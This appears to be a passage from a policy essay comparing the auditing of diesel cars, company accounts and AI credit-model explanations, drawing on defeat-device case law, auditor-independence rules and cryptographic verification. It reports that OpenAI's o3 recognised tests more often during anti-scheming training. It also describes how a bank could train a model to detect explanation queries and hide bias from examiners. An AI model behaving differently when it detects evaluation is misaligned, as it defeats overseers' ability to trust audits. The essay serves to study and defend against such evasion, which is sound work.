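California has focused on the auditors. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed AB 1405 in September 2026, creating a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. According to an early analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill covered audits that another state law requires an independent auditor to carry out. A CalMatters summary published before the bill became law says that auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it or retaliate against whistleblowers. A state agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case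 to the attorney general. The KPMG case shows why the rule about jobs is useful, although in that case an inspector took a job with the audit firm.

President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

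| Rule | Who appoints the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York City hiring tools | The employer or the tool's supplier | The employer or supplier | No routine inspection; the city enforces the duty to have an audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, regardless of the result | The attorney general enforces the law |
| California AB 1405 | Presumably the company, from the register | Presumably the company | A state agency can investigate and remove auditors |
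| White House accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | An overseer whom the president said he would name; no legal enforcement |

These rules resemble the consulting ban in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act more than the reform in Gujarat. They leave an auditor's main conflict of interest, the hope of being hired again, in place and mostly restrict the others. California comes closest to supervising auditors, but it investigates alleged violations, which is a weaker check than repeating a random sample of every auditor's work.

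### Can independence repair weak evidence?

A sceptic might reply that the choice of auditor hardly matters if the evidence is poor. Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests even in the laboratory of California's regulator, which the company had not hired.

The Gujarat reform cut false reports of compliance by 80% without giving auditors better instruments, because the existing ones were already adequate. A sample of chimney gas contains the pollutant itself, and the plant cannot program the sample to look clean. The problem was that auditors skipped the measurement or recorded a different result, which better incentives can correct.

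Suppose a financial supervisor applied the whole package to credit models. It assigns an examiner to each bank at random, pays a fixed fee plus a bonus for accuracy, and has a second examiner repeat 20% of the work. Both examiners run SHAP through the bank's interface, and the deceptive model causes SHAP to report a weight of zero for age each time. Because the two results match, the first examiner earns the full bonus for a false result. The second examiner would need different evidence to catch the error, such as the bank's decisions on otherwise similar applicants of different ages.

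Auditors help to decide how good their evidence is, which the sceptic's reply overlooks. Wirecard's auditor could have asked the Singapore bank about the missing money years earlier. In Gujarat, auditors hired by the plants could have taken honest readings with the equipment they already had. An examiner who depends on a bank for next year's contract has little reason to send unannounced queries or contact customers the bank refused, since either could uncover something the bank wouldn't want in the report.

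## What the law counts as cheating a test

A car or a model that behaves differently during a test can still be legal. Engines need different settings in very cold air, and a bank may have good reasons to be wary of thousands of near-identical queries. Lawmakers and courts have defined cheating in two ways. Under a definition by effect, a design is illegal if it weakens emissions control in normal use, whatever its makers intended. Under a definition by purpose, a design is illegal only if its purpose is to make the car perform better during a test than on the road.

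Volkswagen's software counts as cheating under both definitions. The definitions give different results for timers, temperature settings and other designs that help a car pass the test but may have an innocent explanation.

### The US rule

The US rule for passenger cars, section 86.1803-01 of the Code of Federal Regulations, starts from the auxiliary emission control device. This is any part of the design that senses a condition, such as temperature, speed or gear, in order to switch on, adjust, delay or switch off part of the emissions control. Such a device is a defeat device if it reduces the effectiveness of the emissions control under conditions that a driver can reasonably expect in normal use. There are four exceptions:

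- The official test substantially includes those conditions.
- The vehicle needs the device for protection against damage or accident.
- The device does no more than starting the engine requires.
- An emergency vehicle, such as an ambulance, needs the device to do its work.

The definition does not require intent to cheat. An innocent reason, such as General Motors's stalling problem, helps a company only if it fits one of the exceptions.

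A manufacturer must also list every auxiliary device when it applies for a certificate, and must explain why any device that reduces the effectiveness of emissions controls is not a defeat device. Regulators can therefore act against a company for leaving a device off the list. If they suspect a defeat device, rules published by the Environmental Protection Agency (2013) require the manufacturer to show that the car's design does not "unnecessarily reduce" the emissions control achieved in the official tests.

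An older US rule for off-road diesel engines, *Sec. 89.107 Defeat devices* in the Code of Federal Regulations, did mention recognising the test. It defined a defeat device as one that "senses operation outside normal emission test conditions" and reduces emissions control. It also covered any auxiliary device that reduces emissions control in normal use, so a regulator did not have to show that the device could recognise a test.

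### The EU rule and thermal windows

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 715/2007* (2007) combines the two US definitions in one sentence. Article 3(10) defines a defeat device as any element of design that senses a parameter "for the purpose of" adjusting the emissions control and that reduces the control's effectiveness in normal use. Article 5(2) bans such devices, with exceptions for protecting the engine and operating the vehicle safely, for starting the engine, and for conditions that the test substantially includes. The ICCT's *Defeat Devices Under the U.S. and EU Passenger Vehicle Emissions Testing Regulations* (2016) notes that a device that meets an exception is not a defeat device in the United States, whereas in the EU it remains one but is exempt from the ban. The EU did not require manufacturers to declare their auxiliary strategies until 2016.

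The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted the definition of a defeat device in December 2020, in a French case about software that recognised the approval test. It held that the software was a defeat device and that courts must read the exceptions strictly. A manufacturer can use the exception for engine protection only to prevent sudden damage that makes the vehicle dangerous to drive, not gradual clogging or wear.

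The CJEU's *GSMB Invest* (2022) extended the ban to a thermal window, a setting that fully controls emissions only within a range of outside temperatures. The car recirculated its exhaust fully only between 15 and 33 °C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. Laboratories ran the official test at 20 to 30 °C, so the car was always tested in its clean mode, even though it had no software to recognise a speed profile. Temperatures below 15 °C are common in Europe, so the court held that the window weakened emissions control in normal use. It also refused to apply the exception for protecting the engine to a device that would have to operate for most of the year, because the exception would then undo the ban.

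In a companion case decided the same day, Volkswagen had removed its test recognition with a software update that included the thermal window. A ban limited to test recognition might have allowed that update.

### The English ruling of July 2026

English courts still apply the 2007 regulation to older cars, but since Brexit they do not have to follow CJEU rulings made after 2020. Diesel car owners have brought about 1.6 million claims in England against 16 manufacturers. The High Court first examined 20 sample vehicles made by Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. The owners alleged roughly 40 defeat devices, but did not claim that any was the same as Volkswagen's.

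*Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (Cockerill, 2026), a judgment of 10 July 2026, defined a defeat device by its purpose. The device must sense one or more features of the test or its boundary, and must "objectively" have the purpose of making the emissions control work better when the device senses the test than on the road.

"Objectively" means that a court can infer the purpose from how the device works, without a confession or an incriminating email. *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), the High Court's official summary of its judgment, says more simply that there must be an intention. That sounds stricter, but only the full judgment is authoritative.

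Cockerill rejected Mercedes's argument that a device must recognise the test cycle itself. Under that rule, she reasoned, a manufacturer could cheat by detecting conditions slightly wider than the test. Her definition therefore includes what she calls boundary devices. Their hallmarks are that their settings lie close to the limits of the test and that there is no good reason for them to start there.

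Cockerill also allowed some designs that respond to the test. Some cars can detect preparations for a test and empty their NOx trap beforehand, so that every test starts from the same condition. She did not consider this objectionable in itself, because it makes results repeatable.

The English and EU courts disagree on several points.

| Question | CJEU | English High Court |
| --- | --- | --- |
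| Must the device recognise the test or its boundary? | No, a thermal window can be enough | Yes |
| What is normal use? | Conditions that are common in the EU, including temperatures below 15 °C | 3 to 30 °C, up to an altitude of about 600 metres, and not at the very top of the engine's range |
| Does protecting the exhaust gas recirculation valve count as protecting the engine? | No | Yes |
| Can the engine exception cover a device that operates for most of the year? | No | Yes |

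In Cockerill's view, hers was the first court to hear detailed expert evidence on how diesel engines work. She said she would have hesitated to depart from the later EU rulings if those courts had heard similar evidence.

### What the court upheld

Three of the 20 vehicles contained a defeat device. A later judgment in the same litigation, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (Constable, 2026), summarised how the two types of device worked.

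One Mercedes had software that kept the engine cooler than usual, which stopped other settings from cutting exhaust gas recirculation. The software ran only if the air was between 15 and 35 °C and several other conditions held. It also had a timer that, for an engine started at 20 to 30 °C, ran for 1,300 to 1,600 seconds, slightly longer than the official test's 1,180. Fiat's timer had a similar limit. Mercedes's expert could not give a credible reason for the design, and the company had removed it in a software update in December 2015.

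Two Peugeot-Citroën models split the main fuel injection into two parts under conditions that matched the most demanding phase of the test. This was mainly to reduce noise and soot, but a timer meant that the device hardly ever operated outside the test. It ran for only one second in road tests. Cockerill concluded that the way it worked gave the greatest benefit in the official test.

The purpose definition can cover devices that the effect definition does not, so a manufacturer can break the English rule with a device whose effect nobody has measured. Cockerill held Mercedes liable for its device even though she found that the owners had not proved it reduced the effectiveness of the emissions control.

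A broader definition would still have covered more devices overall. The official summary says so, and adds that most of the allegations would have failed anyway. Constable counts twelve devices that would have been illegal on the alternative findings: one of ten alleged against Mercedes, three of six against Peugeot-Citroën, and four of eight each against Renault and Nissan. The owners calculated that these devices would affect 12 of the 20 vehicles. (Constable's list includes none for Ford, although the summary says that each of the lead manufacturers would have had at least one.)

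The ruling may not be final. On 8 October 2026, the High Court refused the owners permission to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). Their lawyers had said they would ask the Court of Appeal directly (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026). Constable allowed the damages trial against Mercedes to go ahead and put the claims against the other lead manufacturers on hold. Mercedes argues that its customers suffered no loss, and the court had not ruled on this when Law360 published *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

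### Effect or purpose

Cockerill relied partly on the wording of the EU definition, in which a device senses something "for the purpose of" adjusting the emissions control. This is not her best argument, because the definition does not mention sensing a test, and a legitimate cold-weather setting also senses the temperature in order to adjust the emissions control. The same words appear in the US definition of an auxiliary device, which covers both lawful and unlawful designs.

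Cockerill's practical argument is more persuasive. All diesel engines adjust exhaust gas recirculation as conditions change. On the owners' reading, a car would contain a defeat device if it reduced recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point, for a moment, at −10 °C. She thought this would make nearly every car of the period illegal. She also found no fully satisfactory way to isolate one setting's effect on a car's NOx, despite more than 10,000 pages of expert reports.

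These difficulties could also justify a definition based on effect that includes a tolerance. The formal rule of cleanness, also based on effect, sets in advance how much the output may differ, so a tiny adjustment would not violate it. The 2007 regulation had no such figure. All parties to the English case agreed that the legal limits did not apply outside the laboratory test, so the court had no fixed standard for emissions on the road.

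Euro 7's road limits provide that standard. The law bans "manipulation devices", which it defines as designs that result in a car breaking the rules on the road while appearing to comply in a test. Cockerill took the word "manipulation" as support for her reading, but this part of the definition depends on the result and does not mention sensing or purpose. The law's recitals also call for a broad interpretation in line with the CJEU's rulings.

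Cockerill cites a 2016 EU regulation under which a car fails if collecting data from its engine computer changes its emissions or performance. The law treats any such change as a defeat device, so a regulator does not have to prove why it happens.

### Signing the accounts

Accounts have no engine that can be designed to cheat a test, so accounting law concentrates on what people tell investors and auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and the finance chief of a listed US company to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state in writing that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that they have told the auditor about any fraud involving management. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report risks up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the act was wilful.

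A separate provision makes it illegal for directors and executives, or anyone acting under their direction, to mislead or manipulate an auditor. They violate the SEC's version of the rule if they knew or should have known that their action could make the accounts materially misleading.

The HealthSouth fraud was an early test of the certification rule. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part, including one who admitted certifying false accounts. Its founder, Richard Scrushy, was the first chief executive to face charges under the rule. He said his staff had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A signature makes it harder for executives to say the accounts were somebody else's job, but prosecutors still have to prove what the executives knew.

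### What AI laws punish

The EU AI Act punishes companies for giving false information, but it does not ban models that detect an audit. The practices it forbids, in Article 5, concern what AI systems do to people, such as exploiting their vulnerabilities or scoring their social behaviour.

| Provision | Who it covers | Offence | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 99(5) | Companies answering national authorities or the bodies that certify AI systems | Supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover |
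| Article 101 | Providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models | Supplying such information to the European Commission, refusing it access to a model for evaluation, or breaking other duties, intentionally or negligently | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

For most companies, the maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts. Article 99 sets a lower maximum for misleading an authority than for breaking most of the Act's other duties. The maximum for breaking those other duties is the same as under Article 101.

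In the loan example, suppose a supervisor asks the bank for the SHAP weights, and the bank reports zero for age although it knows that its model penalises young applicants. Article 99(5) fits this case well. Whether it applies is less clear if the supervisor sends the queries itself and the model returns misleading scores. A lawyer could argue that the bank supplied those scores in reply to a request, or that it merely gave access to a working system. Article 99(5) does not cover a misleading explanation given to the refused applicant or to a private auditor with no official role in certifying the system.

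California's law on frontier AI models, SB 53 of 2025, also bans materially false or misleading statements, in this case about catastrophic risks and how a developer manages them. Its reporting rules address the model's behaviour more directly. A developer must notify the state if a model uses deceptive techniques to get around the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The law requires a report but does not ban the model, and a biased credit model would fall well outside the law.

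General laws against fraud can fill some of the gaps, as they did when Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy and obstruction. But they usually require proof that somebody meant to deceive.

### Models that learn to recognise tests

Unlike Volkswagen's software, a machine-learning model can learn during training to recognise tests without anyone planning it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that training had cut covert misbehaviour by OpenAI's o3 model in tests from 13% to 0.4%. They also found that the model recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the fall.

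A purpose definition fits such a model badly, because nobody chose to make it sense a test and it may have no separate part that does so. Cockerill's objective approach could cover more cases than one that depends on finding guilty engineers. A model that behaves well only under conditions close to those of the test, with no good reason for the difference, has both hallmarks of a boundary device. But her judgment concerns settings that engineers chose, and a developer could reasonably reply that a pattern learned in training has no purpose.

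A simpler kind of unintended difference can affect a credit model. The bank's records may contain hardly anyone aged 24 who earns €40,000, so the model's score for such a person is little more than a guess. SHAP still uses that score to calculate the weights for income and age. If the guess is poor, the explanation may misstate how the model treats real applicants. The bank has hidden nothing, so under a purpose definition it has not cheated, even if the refused applicant gets a misleading explanation.

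A definition based on effect covers both models, because the examiner only has to show that the behaviour differs. Automatically punishing a company for a difference it neither wanted nor knew about would be harsh. The law can use the effect to decide whether a test result still counts as evidence, but require knowledge or negligence for punishment.

### What a rule for explanations would need

A rule for AI explanations based on effect would need a stated tolerance, as the English case shows, and exceptions for legitimate designs. Suppose competitors could copy the bank's model by sending it thousands of queries. To prevent this, the interface rounds each score to the nearest 10 whenever a customer's account sends too many similar queries. An examiner who triggers this safeguard gets SHAP weights of about 21.7 for income, 16.7 for age and 1.7 for debt, instead of 21, 15 and 4. Debt loses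 more than half its weight, although the bank was only protecting its model.

The US approach to auxiliary devices could deal with this. The bank would declare the safeguard in advance, explain the need for it and switch it off for the examiner. An undeclared safeguard with the same effect would be a violation, and the examiner would not have to prove why the bank installed it. The bank should also have to justify any difference the examiner finds, because only the bank has the model's code and training records. Cockerill gave a similar reason for making carmakers prove that an exception applies.

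The rule would also have to deal with choices that merely flatter the company. Ford compared tuning a car for the test to putting your best foot forward in a job application. Cockerill accepted this where the manufacturer already knew that the car would pass without the extra tuning. By the same reasoning, a bank could choose a favourable comparison customer if other reasonable choices would give age a similar weight. But if the weight of age falls from 15 points to zero only because of that choice, the bank is using the comparison to hide the effect of age.

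Rules about design would not stop a bank from handing over a different model or inventing the explanation, so a ban on misleading examiners would still be necessary. The ban should also cover misleading auditors whom the company hires, as the accounting rule does. An executive could certify that the examined model is the one in use and that the company has disclosed every difference it knows of between how the model behaves under examination and in ordinary use. A developer whose own tests show that a model has learned to recognise examinations could not honestly sign that certificate without reporting the problem, even if nobody had intended the model to learn this.

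## What cars and accounts have that explanations lack

A laboratory can measure the NOx in a car's exhaust, and a bank can check how much money a company has in its account. These quantities exist whether or not a company reports them. But how much an applicant's age counted in a credit decision depends on the method chosen to calculate it. Examiners also can't buy a bank's model and keep it, as testers can with a car, and they have nothing like the accounting standards that auditors use to judge accounts.

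### Two true explanations of one refusal

In the loan example, suppose the bank explains its refusal by comparing the applicant with the approved customer most like her. That customer is 24, earns €28,000, owes €9,000 and scores 70. The bank has two other customers who each differ from that customer in only one feature, and both score below the cut-off of 50.

| Comparison customer | Score | Weight of income | Weight of age | Weight of debt |
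| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 45, earns €28,000, owes €9,000 | 46 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Aged 24, earns €40,000, owes €9,000 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

SHAP attributes the whole gap to the applicant's age if the bank compares her with the older customer, and to her income if it compares her with the better-paid one. Both calculations are correct and use the same model, but a bank that fears a discrimination claim will prefer the income explanation. Bordt and colleagues give a similar example with a whole data set as the comparison. They explained one person's result first against that person's population group and then against everybody, and almost all the weight moved from one feature to another.

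They argue that nobody can remove this ambiguity. An explanation method uses only the features and the model's outputs, so if a medical model has no data on smoking, the method may attribute a disease caused by smoking to the patient's age. Even within those limits, a better method couldn't uncover the one true reason for a complicated model's decision, because there isn't one. Every method relies on an assumption about what counts as influence. Researchers can rule out methods that hardly respond to the model, but they can't show which of two sensible methods is more correct. A company can therefore choose the explanation that suits it, and nobody can prove that explanation wrong.

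Counterfactual explanations have the same problem. They describe a change that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in data on German loan applicants. An explanation can also look convincing when there is nothing to explain. They trained one classifier properly on breast tumour data, to 96% accuracy, and another on the same data with random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart.

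A car, too, has no single true emissions figure until somebody chooses a drive. The Nissan van emitted more than three times as much NOx on the wavy cycle as on the official one. The weight of age is also a definite number once somebody has chosen the explanation method and the comparison customer, and anyone with access to the model can recalculate it. But every drive measures the same thing, the mass of gas that people will breathe, whereas LIME and SHAP measure different things, and neither has a better claim to be called the influence of age.

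### Claims that one query can disprove

Bordt and colleagues also doubt that checking explanations is worthwhile. An examiner has to query the model to find out whether an explanation has anything to do with it. But an examiner who can query the model could ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates for men and women in data she chooses. Bordt and colleagues consider the explanations useless once an examiner has this access.

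This is a strong argument if the examiner is looking for discrimination. It is weaker for a refused applicant, who can't query the model and wants to know why she was refused. It also applies mainly to explanations that assign weights. A company can make narrower claims about its model, and some of them are easy to check.

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studied the claim that changing a certain feature never changes the decision. The auditor submits pairs of applicants who differ only in that feature, and a single pair with different decisions disproves the claim. The eight scores in the loan example contain four such pairs for each feature.

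| Feature changed | Pairs with different decisions | SHAP weight in the original explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income (€28,000 or €40,000) | 2 of 4 | 21 |
| Age (24 or 45) | 2 of 4 | 15 |
| Debt (€3,000 or €9,000) | 0 of 4 | 4 |

The bank can't influence these counts by choosing a convenient comparison customer. They also measure something different from SHAP. Debt has a weight of 4 but never changes a decision here, though it might if the auditor tried a debt of €30,000.

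Testing can disprove a claim that something never happens, but can't prove it. If the decisions match in all 300 randomly chosen pairs, the auditor can be fairly confident that the feature matters in less than 1% of pairs, but not that it never matters.

Yadav and colleagues asked whether explanations could reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. They assumed that the auditor knows what type of model the company uses and that the company answers truthfully. Under those assumptions, the reduction depends heavily on the type of explanation.

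- **Counterfactuals.** For a linear model, which adds up the features with fixed weights and refuses anyone beyond a cut-off, one query is enough. The shortest route to the nearest approved profile changes each feature in proportion to its weight. If the weights of income, age and debt are 3, 4 and 0, the nearest approved profile differs from the applicant in income and age but has exactly the same debt.
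- **Anchors.** An anchor describes a range of cases that nearly all get the same decision, such as everyone who earns between €20,000 and €30,000 and owes more than €8,000. In the worst case, anchors tell the auditor nothing that the decisions don't. In an experiment on census data about income, typical anchors cut the number of queries by more than half.
- **Decision paths.** A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of questions about the features, and the company reports the questions that led to each decision. The auditor looks for the feature in that path and, if it isn't there, changes the applicant to explore another branch. On data about credit card defaults, the auditor needed an average of 54 queries to find that a large tree used the customer's sex, compared with 905 for random pairs. On data about forests, the averages were 2 and 9.

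Explanations may no longer save queries if the company lies. An auditor can't tell if every answer comes from a model other than the one the company uses. If the decisions are genuine but the explanations may be false, the auditor has to check the explanations, which can take more queries than auditing without them. The number of queries needed to check an anchor to within a margin Δ grows with 1/Δ², while the number of random pairs needed without explanations grows only with 1/Δ. For a margin of 1%, that is 10,000 compared with 100, before constant factors. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring anchors when the company is likely to lie, which is close to Bordt and colleagues' advice.

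Customers who pool their decisions and explanations are in a weaker position, because they can't choose the queries. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves how much data such a group would need. An explanation such as LIME's describes the model only in a small region around one person, so the group can test it only if enough other customers fall within that region. If the region covers half the range of each of 20 unrelated features, and people are spread evenly, only about one person in a million falls inside (0.5²⁰). Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that customers can't audit typical explanations of complex models this way, and that an auditor with more access to the model is needed. Their proof doesn't cover SHAP, which doesn't define a region.

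A bank could give the refused applicant a narrower explanation that she can use by telling her that the model would have approved her with an income of €40,000. An examiner can check this with one query to the model. She can check it herself by applying again once she earns that much, but only if the bank still uses the same model.

### Holding on to the model

A tester who buys a car can keep it and test it again next year. A bank can replace its credit model overnight, and nobody outside the bank will see any difference until the decisions change. Banks have honest reasons to update their models, so banning changes would not be sensible, but an examiner needs to know which model made each decision.

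The simplest remedy is for the bank to deposit a copy of each version with a supervisor or another trusted third party. Yadav and colleagues suggest that this third party could also answer the auditor's queries, which would stop the bank from answering with a different model. The auditor would still have to compare the copy with real decisions, as with the customers' letters described earlier.

A log can connect the deposited copy of the model to the bank's decisions. The bank records each decision with a fingerprint of the model that made it. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The bank could also send the supervisor a fingerprint of the log each evening, so that any later change to the log could be detected. But the bank writes the entries, so it could use one model and record the fingerprint of another. The auditor can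 catch this by rerunning some of the recorded cases on the deposited copy.

An auditor can detect some changes to a commercial language model without the provider's help by comparing its behaviour with earlier records. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) simulated a service that secretly switched to a cheaper model. The auditor had recorded the original model's token counts for a fixed set of prompts (tokens are the pieces into which a language model divides text). The counts matched exactly before the switch and differed by 71 to 73 tokens afterwards. This check would miss a switch to a model that divides text in the same way.

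*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses the harder case of a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor uses a copy of the advertised model to calculate how unlikely each answer is. Honest providers use different settings, which can make all their answers somewhat more or less predictable, so the method first corrects for any shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still look very unlikely.

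With 200 requests, of which about 10% went to a substitute, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 services that the researchers classed as honest. In one setting, it detected nothing even with 400 requests. The substitute there was the previous version of the same model, run on its developer's own platform. This gap matters because a provider that wants to undo a change made for an audit might well go back to an older version.

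A credit model is easier to compare with its deposited copy than a language model is. It usually gives the same applicant the same score every time, so the live model and the copy should agree exactly.

### Proving where an explanation came from

Some banks will refuse to hand over a copy of their model because it is valuable. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a bank to prove that a LIME explanation came from its model while keeping the model secret. The method uses two tools from cryptography. The first is a commitment, a short code the bank publishes that fixes the model's internal numbers without revealing them. The bank can't later match the code to a different model. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation on secret data is correct without revealing the data.

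1. Before it handles any applications, the bank publishes a commitment to its model. It also publishes or commits to LIME's settings.
2. The applicant sends her data and a random number. The bank combines her number with one that it committed to earlier, and the result determines which altered copies of her LIME generates. The bank therefore can't keep drawing copies until it finds a flattering set.
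3. The bank sends back the decision, the explanation and a proof. The proof covers how LIME drew the copies, what the model answered for each one and how LIME fitted its linear formula to the answers.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof against the published commitment.

LIME searches for the formula with the smallest error, and repeating that search inside a proof would be slow. The proof instead includes a lower bound that no formula's error can fall below, and shows that the error of the bank's formula is very close to it.

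The researchers tested the system on small models: neural networks with two layers of 16 units and forests of five or six decision trees. LIME made only 300 altered copies. For the networks, a server with 64 processors took up to 1.5 minutes to produce a proof, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. At around 1.2 minutes per proof, producing proofs for 100,000 decisions a year would keep one such server busy for a little over 80 days, which a bank could afford.

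The proof does not rule out a deceptive model. Yadav and colleagues point out that a company could train a model to make biased decisions while giving harmless explanations. If the bank committed to a model like the one Slack and colleagues built, LIME would give age no weight, and the proof would correctly confirm that LIME had done so. The bank could also choose convenient settings for LIME at the start, although the commitment stops it from changing them between customers.

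Proofs of training could close part of this gap. *ZKBoost* (2026) lets a company prove that its model is what XGBoost, a popular program for building decision-tree models, produces from a data set the company has committed to. This would rule out a detector added by hand, but not one learned from doctored data. A bank could add thousands of invented applicants that resemble explanation queries, label them according to the presentable rule, and let XGBoost learn to treat queries differently.

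An auditor would have to examine the data as well. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a scheme called ZkAudit, in which the company commits to its data and model and proves that the model was trained on that data. Auditors can later ask for the result of any calculation on the two. They could ask how many training records resemble LIME's queries, or submit pairs of applicants who differ only in age. The company would make its commitment before it knew the questions.

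Researchers disagree about whether such proofs are practical for large language models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) reports a provable version of DeepSeek-V3, a large model, and calls the approach scalable. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered such proofs as a product, and it puts the cost for the largest models orders of magnitude above what is commercially viable. The disagreement may be partly about what to measure, since a proof can be short and quick to check but very expensive to produce.

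Secure hardware is a cheaper alternative. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) builds on earlier work that runs a model in a sealed part of a processor. The processor then certifies which model the auditor tested and under what conditions. This requires trusting the hardware's maker. The certificate covers only what ran inside the sealed part, so the bank would have to make its everyday decisions there too.

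### No accounting standards for explanations

Accountants also deal with quantities that have no single true value. If a company buys a machine for €100,000 and expects to use it for five years, it can charge €20,000 a year against its profit. If it expects to use it for ten years, it charges €10,000. Nobody can check either figure by measuring the wear on the machine. Accounting standards therefore limit the acceptable methods and require the company to disclose its method and apply it consistently. An auditor can then say whether the accounts follow the rules, even though another company might reasonably have reported a different profit.

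An examiner of an AI explanation has much less to check it against. In September 2025, the international standards organisation ISO published ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on the explainability of AI systems (ISO, 2025). According to the summary from BSI, the British standards body, it describes approaches and methods that can meet the needs of different groups, from researchers to end users, and gives guidance on when each one is suitable. That helps a bank choose between LIME and SHAP, but it does not set which comparison customer the bank must use to explain a refusal. A bank could therefore follow the guidance and still choose either row of the table at the start of this section.

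Regulators could write such a rule for one purpose at a time. For US refusal notices, they could require the profile that Shanklin and colleagues favour, one just above the approval threshold. Both customers in the table could qualify, so the rule would also have to cover cases where several comparisons are acceptable, perhaps by requiring the bank to report the range. Across the three comparison customers used so far for this applicant (the original and the two in the table), the weight of age runs from 0 to 24 points and that of income from 0 to 30. A range is less satisfying than a single number, but reporting it would prevent the bank from leaving age out.

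A precise rule can also be easier to game. If every bank had to use SHAP with one published comparison profile, a developer would know exactly which mixtures of the applicant and the profile SHAP would feed to the model, and could build the model to give those acceptable scores. Volkswagen's engineers likewise knew the official test cycle in advance. A safer rule would fix the method and the kind of comparison but let the examiner choose the specific comparison customer after the bank has committed to its model.

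### Where software is easier to examine

Testing software costs far less than testing cars. West Virginia University received about $69,000 to measure three cars. API-TAIL collected nearly 144,000 answers from language models for about $30 in charges, and one audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents and took a few minutes on a graphics processor. An examiner with a copy of a small credit model could take the data of 1,000 real applicants and change each applicant's age to every value from 18 to 80. An ordinary computer could run those 63,000 queries in minutes.

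An examiner can also repeat a software test exactly. Car testers have to allow for drivers' errors, but an examiner who repeats a test on most credit models can ask the bank to explain a change of even one point in the score. Language models are harder to test this way because they usually choose their words partly at random. *API-TAIL* gets identical results from repeated audits of the same answers, but only because its scoring program processes the answers one at a time and uses settings that remove small variations in the hardware's arithmetic.

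Two cars of the same model differ in wear, and each test leaves a car with a warmer engine and more soot in its filter. A copy of an AI model is identical to the original, and the examiner can restore it to its starting state before every test. With a hundred copies running in parallel, the examiner can easily test every combination of conditions, which is hardly feasible on a road. This makes it practical to look for triggers that depend on several conditions at once.

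An examiner who can see inside a model can sometimes settle a claim that no number of queries could prove. If no question in a decision tree mentions age, changing only the applicant's age can never change the decision, though the tree could still use a proxy for age. Neural networks are harder to read, but mathematical methods can establish some facts about them. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) works with sets of features that guarantee the same prediction as long as they stay the same, however the other features change. The guarantee may not be much use to a reader, however. For a picture of a handwritten digit and a network with roughly 230,000 units, the set that existing methods could compute was too large to be meaningful.

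Bordt and colleagues agree that an examiner with the code and training data could run powerful tests, such as retraining the model with different settings. They warn that these tests could require a lot of staff and money if a large team built the system, and still would not identify one correct explanation. If the law requires a real explanation, they think companies should use simpler models that people can read directly. They expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this with a company that had a reason to deceive.
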